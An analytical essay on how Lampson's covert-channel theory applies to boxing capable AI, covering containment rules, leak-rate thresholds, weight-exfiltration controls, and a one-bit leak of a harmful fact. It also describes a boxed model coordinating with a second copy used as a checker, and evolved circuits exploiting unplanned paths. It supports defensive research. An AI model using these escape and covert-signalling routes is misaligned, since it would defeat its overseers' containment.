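# Where the covert-channel analogy misleads for boxing capable AI

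## The confinement problem and how it became a model for AI boxing

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to run another person's program on private data and be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page note that also introduced the term "covert channels" for the hidden paths such a program might use.

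AI boxing means running a possibly dangerous AI system on an isolated computer, tightly limiting what goes in and out, and using only its answers. Around 2012, writers on AI safety began to describe boxing as a confinement problem, and some of them also adopted Lampson's rules. Both problems involve an untrusted program, a useful output and a barrier with a few openings. How much of the older theory applies to boxing depends on details of Lampson's original problem that these writers did not always keep.

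### Customer, service and owner

In Lampson's scenario, a customer calls a program, known as the service, to work on the customer's data. The owner who supplied the service may keep its code secret and may want the data. This happens on a shared machine under a supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates processor time, memory and files.

By 1973 designers knew how to stop a service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it, and Lampson took this for granted. He was concerned with the data that the customer has to give the service. A tax program, for example, must see the customer's income, and it might then send that figure to its owner. It might also calculate the tax wrongly, but Lampson set that problem aside. He wanted to confine an arbitrary program, meaning that no program could leak data from confinement, even if some honest programs stopped working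 there.

A service's bill can leak a customer's data to the service's owner, who has to receive a copy in order to be paid. If the service calculates the price itself, and any amount from $0.00 to $99.99 would look plausible, the owner can program it beforehand to encode the customer's credit grade in the last two digits. The service does its work, reads the grade, and issues a bill for $41.07 instead of the true price of $41.00. The owner then reads the grade off the invoice. A free choice among 10,000 amounts can carry about 13 bits, since log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to somewhere between a few bits and a few tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more. The service can also send information through the amount of computing time it uses if the owner pays for that time. Making the customer pay for it instead prevents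 this leak.

The second leak, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, needs no document. The owner runs another program on the same machine at the same time, and the two programs never exchange a message or touch the same file. The service sends a 1 by computing heavily for a second, or by making the machine move blocks of memory to and from disk, and it sends a 0 by idling. Meanwhile, the owner's program repeats a fixed task and times it, reading a slow second as a 1 and a fast second as a 0. Other people's work disturbs the timing, so the receiver misreads some of the bits, but the sender can repeat each one several times or use a better error-correcting code. With the right encoding, the message gets through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect at all on the machine's performance.

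### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds.

*Storage channels* are places that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. An obvious example is a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious one, also Fraser's, uses file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The owner's program can therefore tell whether the service has a file open by trying to open it for writing. This lets the service signal 1 by opening the file and 0 by leaving it closed, without writing any data. Three such files are enough for a steady stream of bits, with one holding the current bit and the other two acting as "sent" and "received" flags.

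*Legitimate channels* are paths that the service is allowed to use, such as the bill.

*Covert channels* are paths that nobody intended for carrying information, such as the effect on system load.

Later writers on computer security widened the term "covert" to include storage channels, and they commonly divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In Lampson's usage, the file lock is storage and only the load trick is covert. The difference matters for reading his rules, because he left storage to the supervisor. For example, when someone else tries to write a file that the service is reading, the supervisor can switch the service to a private copy, so the writer notices nothing. He thought the hard part was identifying every kind of storage that a supervisor provides.

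### The rules

A confined program must keep no information from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data and hand it over the next time its owner calls it. Lampson considered this requirement easy to enforce in most systems of the time.

*Total isolation*, in which a program makes no calls on any other program, would be enough to confine a program without memory. Lampson stated this rule but immediately rejected it as impractical. A call includes any request to the supervisor, and the file-lock trick shows that even an innocent-looking request can leak information. The load trick is worse because it works through things the supervisor does without an explicit request, such as sharing out processor time.

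He replaced it with *transitivity*. A confined program may call another program, but the called program must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and whoever writes it has to find and block every path by which data could leak through it.

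Lampson's principle for the legitimate and covert channels, *masking*, requires the program to let its caller determine everything it puts into them. A companion rule, *enforcement*, requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour on the covert channels match what the caller specified.

Lampson pointed out that industry already lets customers write their own bills, though he admitted the idea sounds absurd. The vendor publishes a tariff, the buyer works out the price and sends a purchase order, and the vendor accepts or refuses. If the tariff is one cent a record, a customer with 4,100 records submits a bill for $41.00 with the job. The owner can still work out the number of records from the bill, but the customer chose to reveal that and the service added nothing. The owner must accept or refuse the job before the service sees the data, since a refusal that depended on the data would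 itself be a one-bit message.

Masking the load works the same way. The customer specifies, for instance, ten minutes of running time and 500 disk accesses. If the job would finish early or use the disk less, the supervisor slows it down or adds pointless disk accesses to match the specification. The owner's timing program then records the same measurements whatever the data were. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but warned that it could be expensive. A customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer to cap its rate.

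Masking can fail even in a system with no AI. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) supposes that the billing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run, and that the customer can tell only whether a bill looks roughly right. The customer then cannot write the bill, and the only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on how much the bill can leak.

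### From borrowed programs to boxed AI

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) traces the idea of locking up a dangerous machine to Eric Drexler, who suggested confining machines of more than human ability so that people could study and use their outputs safely. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought this would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and expected the prisoner to get free within years by offering them "helpful advice". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed making the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, "leakproof" by keeping early AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. He conceded that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless, because nobody could observe it.

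Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. The liaison, or operator, puts questions to the AI and reads its replies. An oracle is a boxed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Yampolskiy credits the proposal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and adds that oracles could range from a system that answers any question to a specialist that replies only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

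Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, joined the two lines of thought in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). The paper recast Chalmers's question as the "AI confinement problem" of how to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange unauthorised information with the outside, whether by legitimate or by covert channels. Legitimate and covert channels are Lampson's categories. Yampolskiy hoped only that the resulting protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people benefited from the system's work.

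The protocol divides communication into levels, from severe restrictions on input and output to looser ones. Operators start with the strictest level. If it proves safe for a set period, they return the AI to its initial state and try the next, looser level. The reset serves much the same purpose as Lampson's ban on memory. Yampolskiy's catalogue of ways out of the box only partly fits the 1973 scheme. An AI that signals by varying the interval between two beeps of a sound card is using a covert channel in Lampson's sense, but the catalogue also includes bribing a guard, exploiting unknown physics, and a break-in by terrorists who want the AI for themselves.

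In AI boxing, the operator takes the customer's role and the AI takes the service's, but no particular person takes the owner's. Lampson's customer was protecting a set of data from one interested person, whereas an AI box is meant to protect everyone outside it from any harm the AI might cause.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which cites both Lampson and Yampolskiy, shows the shift in its formal definition of a "contained machine". The machine must not leak classified information while computing its answers, and no answer may itself encode or entail such a leak. "Classified" here covers anything that would harm humanity if other agents, possibly superintelligent ones, had free access to it. The first condition is close to Lampson's, but the second has no counterpart in his note, where the answer goes back to the customer who supplied the data.

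James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the subject towards engineering. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) is about testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, before deployment. It treats containment as a special case of running untrusted code, and requires a container to block both unintended channels and storage that persists between tests. Their sequel, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), states that "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" mean the same thing and credits Yampolskiy with defining the problem for computer science.

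Babcock and colleagues list many more things the barrier must prevent than Lampson did, including falsifying tests, hiding dormant copies in the firmware of devices, and breaking into other computers. They argue that disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough, because it would not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. They also looked up the common sandboxing and virtualisation products, which people would use to build a box, in a public database of security flaws. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They therefore proposed containment as a place to test systems whose safety would eventually rest on something else, rather than as a lasting answer to AI safety.

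The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used Lampson's work differently, as a precedent. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, interviewed Jonathan Millen, a longtime covert-channel researcher at the MITRE Corporation. Muehlhauser suggested that Lampson had identified the problem a couple of decades before anyone noticed a real attack, which would make his work an example of useful early safety research. Millen did not confirm this, replying that nobody may ever know when the first attacks happened, because theft by covert channel leaves the original data in place and victims keep quiet about it. His only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was a remark by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, who told a workshop that there had been some but would not elaborate. Millen added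 that researchers in his field usually start from a vulnerability that already exists.

A few months later, MIRI published an essay on AGI safety that cited covert channels as an example of a problem "successfully studied decades in advance of being seen in the wild". That claim is much firmer than Millen's testimony. The precedent may still be sound, but it concerns the timing of research and doesn't support the idea that Lampson's rules would contain an AI.

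*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), does use Lampson's rules themselves. It lists total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement as the "minimum requirements necessary for effective confinement" of advanced AI. The list loses some of Lampson's reasoning. He discarded total isolation, and a program that obeys it makes no calls for transitivity to govern, so the two rules are alternatives and cannot both be minimum requirements. Chen and colleagues also omit the ban on memory and replace Lampson's "not trusted" programs with "unreliable" ones, which is a different property, since a perfectly reliable program can work for the owner. They present oracles as a design that follows these rules, although the operator of an oracle does not determine what it answers.

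### What the rules take for granted

Lampson's rules rest on four assumptions, and each of them looks less secure once the confined program is a capable AI.

Blocking every path through the supervisor requires listing the paths first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered every type of leak he could think of, and he treated them as a complete list only for the sake of a plausibility argument. Current designs still start by assuming a complete list. *Kairos* (2026), a scheme for confining agents built on large language models, routes every outside effect through a small, fixed set of monitored channels and explicitly assumes that there are no others.

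The rules also treat hidden paths as the danger. A confined program may tell its caller anything, and the threat is that information will leak to a third party through the bill or the system load. The rules do not protect the caller from the program's answers.

The two problems also differ in how much is known about the program's aim. Lampson's customer does not know whether a service is dishonest, but does know that a dishonest one would send the customer's data to its owner. People designing a box for AI have no such description of what the system would try to do. Babcock and colleagues filled this gap with the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that a system with almost any goal will seek self-preservation and resources. They noted that even if the thesis is wrong, it can still serve as an upper limit on the difficulty of containment. *Kairos* settles one part of the question by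 assumption. It counts the link to the company that supplies the model as internal and assumes that the company does not collude with an attacker, so its design depends on trusting the party that Lampson suspected.

Finally, the caller must be able to determine in advance what goes out. A customer can calculate a bill from a published tariff and can have the supervisor pad the load profile to a set shape. But an operator who asks an AI an open question can't determine the answer in advance, because they asked in order to learn it.

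## Limiting leakage in bits per second

Lampson's fallback was to slow any leak that nobody could close. The US Defense Department quantified this idea in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for secure computers adopted in 1985 and commonly called the Orange Book. The standard covers machines that hold, say, both Secret and Top Secret files and serve users with different clearances. On such a machine, a hostile program with access to Top Secret files might signal their contents to a partner program at the Secret level.

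### The Orange Book's thresholds

In the standard's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the department called a covert channel "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, and considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted administrators to be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might carry more than 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that they could detect a serious leak and deal with it.

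The figure of 100 came from the computer terminals of the time, many of which ran at about that speed. The department thought it wrong to call a machine secure if secrets could leak from it as fast as a common device normally put out text. Millen's half-joking 1999 retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, identifies the device as the ASR-33 teletype.

The figure of 1 bit per second was a compromise, because every machine of this type has some slow channels deeply embedded in its design, and many ways of slowing a channel further also slow the machine for honest users. Auditing a channel is less burdensome than removing it, so the department could ask for auditing of even slower channels.

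*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) calculates how much limiting a leak can slow honest work in one kind of database. A low-level user can change a record only if every higher-level user's program votes to accept the change. A hostile high-level program can therefore signal 1 by voting no and 0 by voting yes. The system can blur this signal by making every program sometimes vote no at random. If 15 users take part and each votes no one time in ten, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per vote to about 0.15. But all 15 then vote yes only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206), so an honest change needs nearly five attempts on average instead of one.

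Some countermeasures reduce performance much less. One is to make the machine's clock slightly and randomly wrong, which disrupts timing signals. This reduced performance by about 5 or 6% on one VAX computer, according to the National Computer Security Center's official handbook, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). The center also conceded that the department's thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". It argued that the tolerable rate depends on what a particular machine holds and how people use it, so nobody can fix the rate while designing or evaluating the machine. It gave one case in which the thresholds are far too strict and another in which they are far too loose.

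### Where a rate limit works

The limits are too strict for a machine that processes satellite pictures of crops. Each picture has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits, and a job may involve 10,000 pictures. Even a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would take about three and a half minutes to leak each picture. After an hour it would have leaked less than 0.2% of the collection. A thief who wanted more would have to keep the channel running longer, which would give auditors a better chance of noticing it.

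The weights of a large AI model are a similar but much larger target. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years, to leak at 100 bits per second. The Defense Department considered that rate far too high for Top Secret files, but it would be safe for weights because the leak would take so long.

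Anthropic applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It adopted the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) announced more than 100 security controls, most of them standard practice elsewhere. The unusual one was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Someone trying to copy the weights out must either go slowly, which leaves more time for detection, or go fast and cause a surge in traffic that security systems can spot and block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

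In the full report on these safeguards, Anthropic called the control experimental and described it as a step towards possibly keeping weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It also reported that limiting the traffic had a side benefit, because its engineers first had to find out what was leaving and why. Anthropic designed the safeguards as a whole to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and left the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope.

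Anthropic's limit differs from the Orange Book's in what it restricts. The Defense Department was worried about covert channels, but an AI company also has to worry about leaks through the answers it sends to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's server and hides the weights in the answers. If 1,000 gigabytes of answers leave each day, that is about 93 million bits per second, nearly a million times the Orange Book's "high" rate.

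Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, proposed checking a model's answers against what it should have produced. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data, so stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days. Delay on that scale can be nearly as useful as prevention, because newer models may make the stolen one worthless during the many months or years it takes to collect.

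Later work suggests that a model's size protects it from theft less than it once seemed to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved the checking of answers but found that some leaks were still slow enough to escape it. Such leaks could be too slow to carry a whole model but could still carry a small secret. Anthropic has kept adding protections. In November 2026 it delayed its next model by six weeks to work on them, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

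### Short secrets

The Center's other case is a machine that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each protecting a login session of about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the threshold below which the Orange Book no longer calls for audits, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, and the thief can use it for the rest of the session. To keep a key safe for the full eight hours, the Center suggested a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, a fiftieth of the lowest threshold in the standard.

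Millen made the same complaint six years later, using a longer key as his example. He thought it had become hard to regard 100 bits per second as high, since some channels in computer hardware carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. But he also noted that the most valuable thing on a machine is probably a 512-bit encryption key. At 1 bit per second, a rate the Defense Department would usually accept, the whole key leaks in 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes.

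| What leaks | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes/no question | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A 64-bit key | 64 | 0.6 seconds | 64 seconds | 11 minutes |
| A 512-bit key | 512 | 5 seconds | 8.5 minutes | 85 minutes |
| One satellite picture | 2.1 million | 5.8 hours | 24 days | 8 months |
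| One terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

A limit on outgoing traffic can make a terabyte of weights impossible to steal, but it does not protect an API key, a short string of characters that lets a program use a model over the internet. A company that guards its weights well may therefore still lose control of a model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an incident from Anthropic's own Risk Report in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026, after which Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The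 contractors did not use a covert channel, so the incident is not evidence about how such channels work.

### A channel with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that reducing the permitted rate may not be enough to prevent leakage, even if the rate is exactly zero.

They meant capacity in the sense of information theory. (The Orange Book's word is "bandwidth", which they disliked because engineers already use it for the range of frequencies in a signal.) For a channel without noise, take some length of time *n* and count how many different messages the sender could transmit in exactly that time. Call this number |Sₙ|. If the sender can choose among |Sₙ| messages, the choice carries log₂ |Sₙ| bits, so the average rate over that time is

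(log₂ |Sₙ|) / *n*.

Capacity is the limit of this rate as *n* grows without bound.

Now suppose that a channel carries one bit at a time, always correctly, but becomes slower with each use. The first bit takes 1 tick, where a tick is any convenient unit of time. The second takes 2 ticks, the third 4, the fourth 8, and so on, doubling each time. After *k* bits the sender has been able to choose among 2ᵏ messages, and the time spent is

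1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 ticks.

The average rate is therefore *k* / (2ᵏ − 1) bits per tick. Increasing *k* by one adds one to the numerator but more than doubles the denominator, so the rate falls towards zero as *k* grows, and the channel's capacity is zero.

Yet the first four bits arrive without error after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks. If a tick is a thousandth of a second, a spy can send one of 16 prearranged messages in 15 milliseconds, while a 64-bit key would take more than 500 million years. Zero capacity accurately describes how this channel handles long files, but it doesn't prevent a short message from leaking. Moskowitz and Kang also described a channel that has zero capacity even though it transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick, because it transmits only noise after that.

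They proposed to supplement capacity with what they called the *small message criterion*. For each system, somebody has to decide what short leak is tolerable, and the decision has three parts:

- the length of the message in bits, *n*;
- the time in which it gets out, τ;
- the fidelity with which it arrives, ρ, as a percentage.

All three depend on the secret. Whether a 10-bit message leaks in a second or a week may matter a great deal. Fidelity matters because a damaged message can still be useful. If a thief receives a 64-bit key with up to six bits wrong, a computer can quickly try the about 83 million possibilities. Moskowitz and Kang did not offer standard values. They wanted designers to tighten the criterion for more sensitive secrets and to apply it together with a limit on capacity, which remains the right measure for long files.

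They also had a device, the "pump", that took short messages into account. It sits between a low-level sender and a high-level receiver. The sender needs confirmation that its data has arrived, but the timing of these acknowledgements could carry a covert signal back down. The pump therefore stores the data and sends the acknowledgements itself, after random delays based on the receiver's recent average. This makes it very difficult to send even a tiny message quickly, and it reduces performance only slightly as long as both programs work at about the same speed.

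Moskowitz and Kang's earlier work on covert channels also applies to AI boxing. A box designer who reports only a long-run leakage rate has not shown whether a single damaging bit can get out in the short term.

### A sender that picks the worst fact

The small message criterion requires somebody to know which short messages are dangerous. Schroeder de Witt argues that a capable AI changes this problem because it may be better at finding the dangerous message than the people guarding it.

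His argument continues the billing example, in which the customer can neither write nor fully check the bill and has only an upper limit on how much it leaks. He now supposes that the service and the owner are both strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how the other will understand it. They also share ordinary knowledge of the world. That gives them what economists call Schelling points, choices that people converge on without talking because the choices stand out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station without having planned it.

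Suppose the service handles a customer's medical file and the owner sells life insurance. The file may run to millions of bits, but the service and the owner can both work out, without using the channel, that the owner would most like to know whether the customer has a fatal illness. A single bit is then enough to leak the answer and do most of the possible harm.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting leakage does not by itself limit harm. No sender, however cunning, can get more bits through a channel than its capacity allows, but a few bits can still do serious harm. He considers the objection that this is only data compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook. He accepts that description but thinks it misses the danger, which lies in the sender's choice of what to keep.

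He overstates the contrast with older software. He says an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other fragment of the data. That is true of an honest program, but the author of a hostile one can choose the target in advance, as the owner in Lampson's billing example had chosen the credit grade. The keys that worried Millen and the Center are also short secrets that a thief would go for first. With a strategic program, nobody has to choose the target beforehand. The program can search data that its maker never saw, find the most damaging fact, and rely on the receiver to guess what the bit refers to.

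The inference from small leak to small harm is sound again, according to Schroeder de Witt, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact that they could single out.

Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to convey the fact. For a yes/no fact with equal odds, it is 1 bit. If the fact is whether a customer has an illness that affects one customer in a hundred, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. When harm is spread thinly over a large record, as with the satellite pictures, ordinary capacity limits easily satisfy the entropy condition, and the old reasoning works.

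When the harm depends on one or two facts, that condition is much harder to meet than it looks. A rate limit has to hold for as long as the fact matters. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, left open for a day, carries 8,640 bits, and even one-word answers, a familiar proposal for making an AI safe to question, can each carry a bit. Keeping the leak just below the fact's entropy is not enough either. If half a bit leaks about an evenly balanced yes/no fact, the receiver can guess correctly about 89% of the time. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges elsewhere in his note that limiting harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the fact. For a strategic sender, that means removing the channel, which the designers had already found they could not do.

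#### The reply from quantitative information flow

Security theorists had already stopped treating all bits as equal. In quantitative information flow, which measures leaks, an analyst can specify what an attacker would gain from each possible guess about a secret. The analyst then measures a leak by how much it raises the attacker's expected gain.

Suppose a record holds ten unrelated yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and only one of them is damaging. An attacker scores one point for guessing that fact correctly. The attacker expects half a point if nothing leaks, and still expects half a point if the nine harmless facts leak, even though nine bits have escaped. If only the damaging fact leaks, one bit has escaped, but the attacker expects a full point. The theory therefore already accounts for the gap between leakage and harm, and Schroeder de Witt does not claim to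 have discovered it. He argues that the theory requires the analyst to decide in advance how many points each guess earns, whereas strategic agents may choose for themselves which fact matters, using shared knowledge that the analyst lacks.

That answer is right about how analysts usually work, but some guarantees hold for any fact the sender might choose. A receiver who gets one leaked bit could instead have guessed it by tossing a coin and acted on the guess, which would have been right half the time. So one bit can at most double what the receiver could have expected to gain without it, and *k* bits can multiply that gain by at most 2ᵏ.

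How reassuring this guarantee is depends on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the leak. Four leaked bits improve the chance of guessing a 512-bit key from 1 in 2⁵¹² to 1 in 2⁵⁰⁸, which is still hopeless. But an attacker who already has a 50% chance of guessing a yes/no fact needs only one bit to be certain. The guarantee does not hold at all if a wrong guess would harm the attacker. A fraudster who would go to prison for choosing the wrong victim won't act on a 50% chance, and so gains nothing without the leak, but one reliable bit can make the crime worthwhile. Schroeder de Witt's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the bit tells someone whether or when to act.

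#### Whether better overseers would help

Schroeder de Witt thinks greater capability helps agents that leak information more than it helps an AI guarding the channel. A more capable overseer mainly gets better at monitoring, probing and reducing capacity, and none of these limits the harm that one well-chosen bit can do. More capable agents get better at choosing the bit and at understanding each other. He argues this from the structure of the problem and has no measurements to support it. He also leaves out that a capable overseer could work out for itself which facts would be most damaging and keep them away from the confined program altogether. Someone who asks a boxed AI to prove a theorem can often withhold such facts, but Lampson's customer could not, because the program needed the data to do its job.

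Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that whatever still gets through cannot cause unacceptable harm. This shifts the designer's attention from the channel to who is listening and what they could do with a message.

### Who would receive the message?

Each covert leak described so far needs a receiver. In Lampson's load trick, the owner runs a second program to time the machine. Moskowitz and Kang's hostile voter needs a low-level partner to watch the results. Millen listed this need among the reasons covert channels are hard to exploit: a hostile program has to find the sensitive data, encode it and send it over a long period without setting off alarms, while a cooperating program runs at the lower level to receive it. In the strategic version, the receiver also has to know what the bit is about without being told.

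A lone boxed AI may have no such partner. For example, it could vary its processor load so that the building's electricity use rose and fell in a pattern. If nobody is looking for a pattern, or nobody who sees it could interpret it, the channel exists but nothing has leaked. Even if the AI sent out its own weights, it would need a computer outside that was ready to collect and run them.

Boxing is easier than Lampson's problem in one respect, because an AI box has no counterpart to the owner unless an outsider takes that role or the designers create one by accident. In Schroeder de Witt's terms, a lone AI may satisfy the condition about shared knowledge because it has nobody to share knowledge with. If it does, the designer can learn something useful about harm from a limit on covert capacity.

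Limiting covert capacity protects only against messages that need a secret partner. The operator already reads the AI's permitted answers in ordinary language, so the limit does nothing to stop a harmful answer.

The AI must also have no partner outside the box. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models playing coordination games reliably settled on the same salient choices. Preliminary work suggests that models acting independently coordinate better when they have common knowledge, shared materials and repeated contact. Researchers have also found that current models have some ability, so far limited, to hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. A second copy of the boxed model would make an especially good receiver, because it has had the same training and is likely to find the same things salient. If a company boxes one copy and uses another to summarise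 or check its output, it has given the boxed copy a partner. An unrelated checker would share less with the boxed model, though two language models trained on much the same text may still have a good deal in common.

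## Evolved circuits that used paths nobody had planned

Nobody can mask a channel or cap its rate without knowing that it exists. Lampson thought a supervisor had a surprisingly large but "certainly not infinite" number of possible channels, and his defence was to list them all and block each one. Two electronics experiments show how a blind search can find physical paths that no engineer would have thought to list.

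### A tone detector with unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment in which a computer designed a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The experiment was done at the University of Sussex and first presented at a conference in 1996. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and which neighbours it took its inputs from.

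The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not allow a clock or an external timing component, either of which would have made the task easy. One cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond (less than 5 billionths of a second). Many people thought that 100 such cells could not perform the task.

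The search used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings and loaded each in turn onto the chip. It then played the circuit ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. The score was how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the two tones, regardless of how the circuit worked. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring of the current strings. Better-scoring strings had more offspring, and each new string carried an average of 2.7 random changes.

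The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, directly or through other cells, and crossed out the cells with no such path, which left about half of them. In a separate test, a program held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. The working circuit used only 32 cells, including some that Thompson had crossed out. One of these sent its output to none of its neighbours, yet the circuit worked very badly when the program held that output constant. Thompson suspected that these cells affected the others through the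 shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

Engineers avoid such effects. They divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and usually add a clock, because otherwise they could not predict what the whole circuit would do. Digital logic accurately describes a chip only if its designers keep to these restrictions. The genetic algorithm had no such restrictions, so it could use any physical behavior of the transistors.

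The evolved circuit was sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

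### An oscillator that picked up radio

The second experiment used a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used a genetic algorithm to try to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied none. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based on oscillation alone gave the algorithm no partial progress to select for. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise.

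Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but showed only a weak, unsteady signal on an oscilloscope. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each test measured the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the signal was steady enough over that time to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had included them as a component. The search also used the switches, which were there only to connect the transistors.

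Layzell found other dependencies of this kind. Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected did not oscillate, and they never fully worked out what determined the real circuits' timing.

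Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A simulated circuit can respond only to influences that a programmer has included, and nobody would have included the computers across the room. Keeping early AI systems in simulated worlds, as Chalmers proposed, could still leave unplanned paths open, because a simulated world runs on a real computer and is itself a program with bugs. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of *Super Mario*, in which human players have used bugs to run their own code. An AI trained to get high scores might do the same, and then look for flaws in the software underneath the game.

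### From the circuits to a confined AI

Neither system was trying to communicate. The genetic algorithm simply selected the circuits that scored best. In Thompson's chip, the unplanned influence passed between neighbouring cells and never left the chip. In Layzell's laboratory, the path ran from the computers into the circuit, whereas a leak needs a path out and someone to receive the message.

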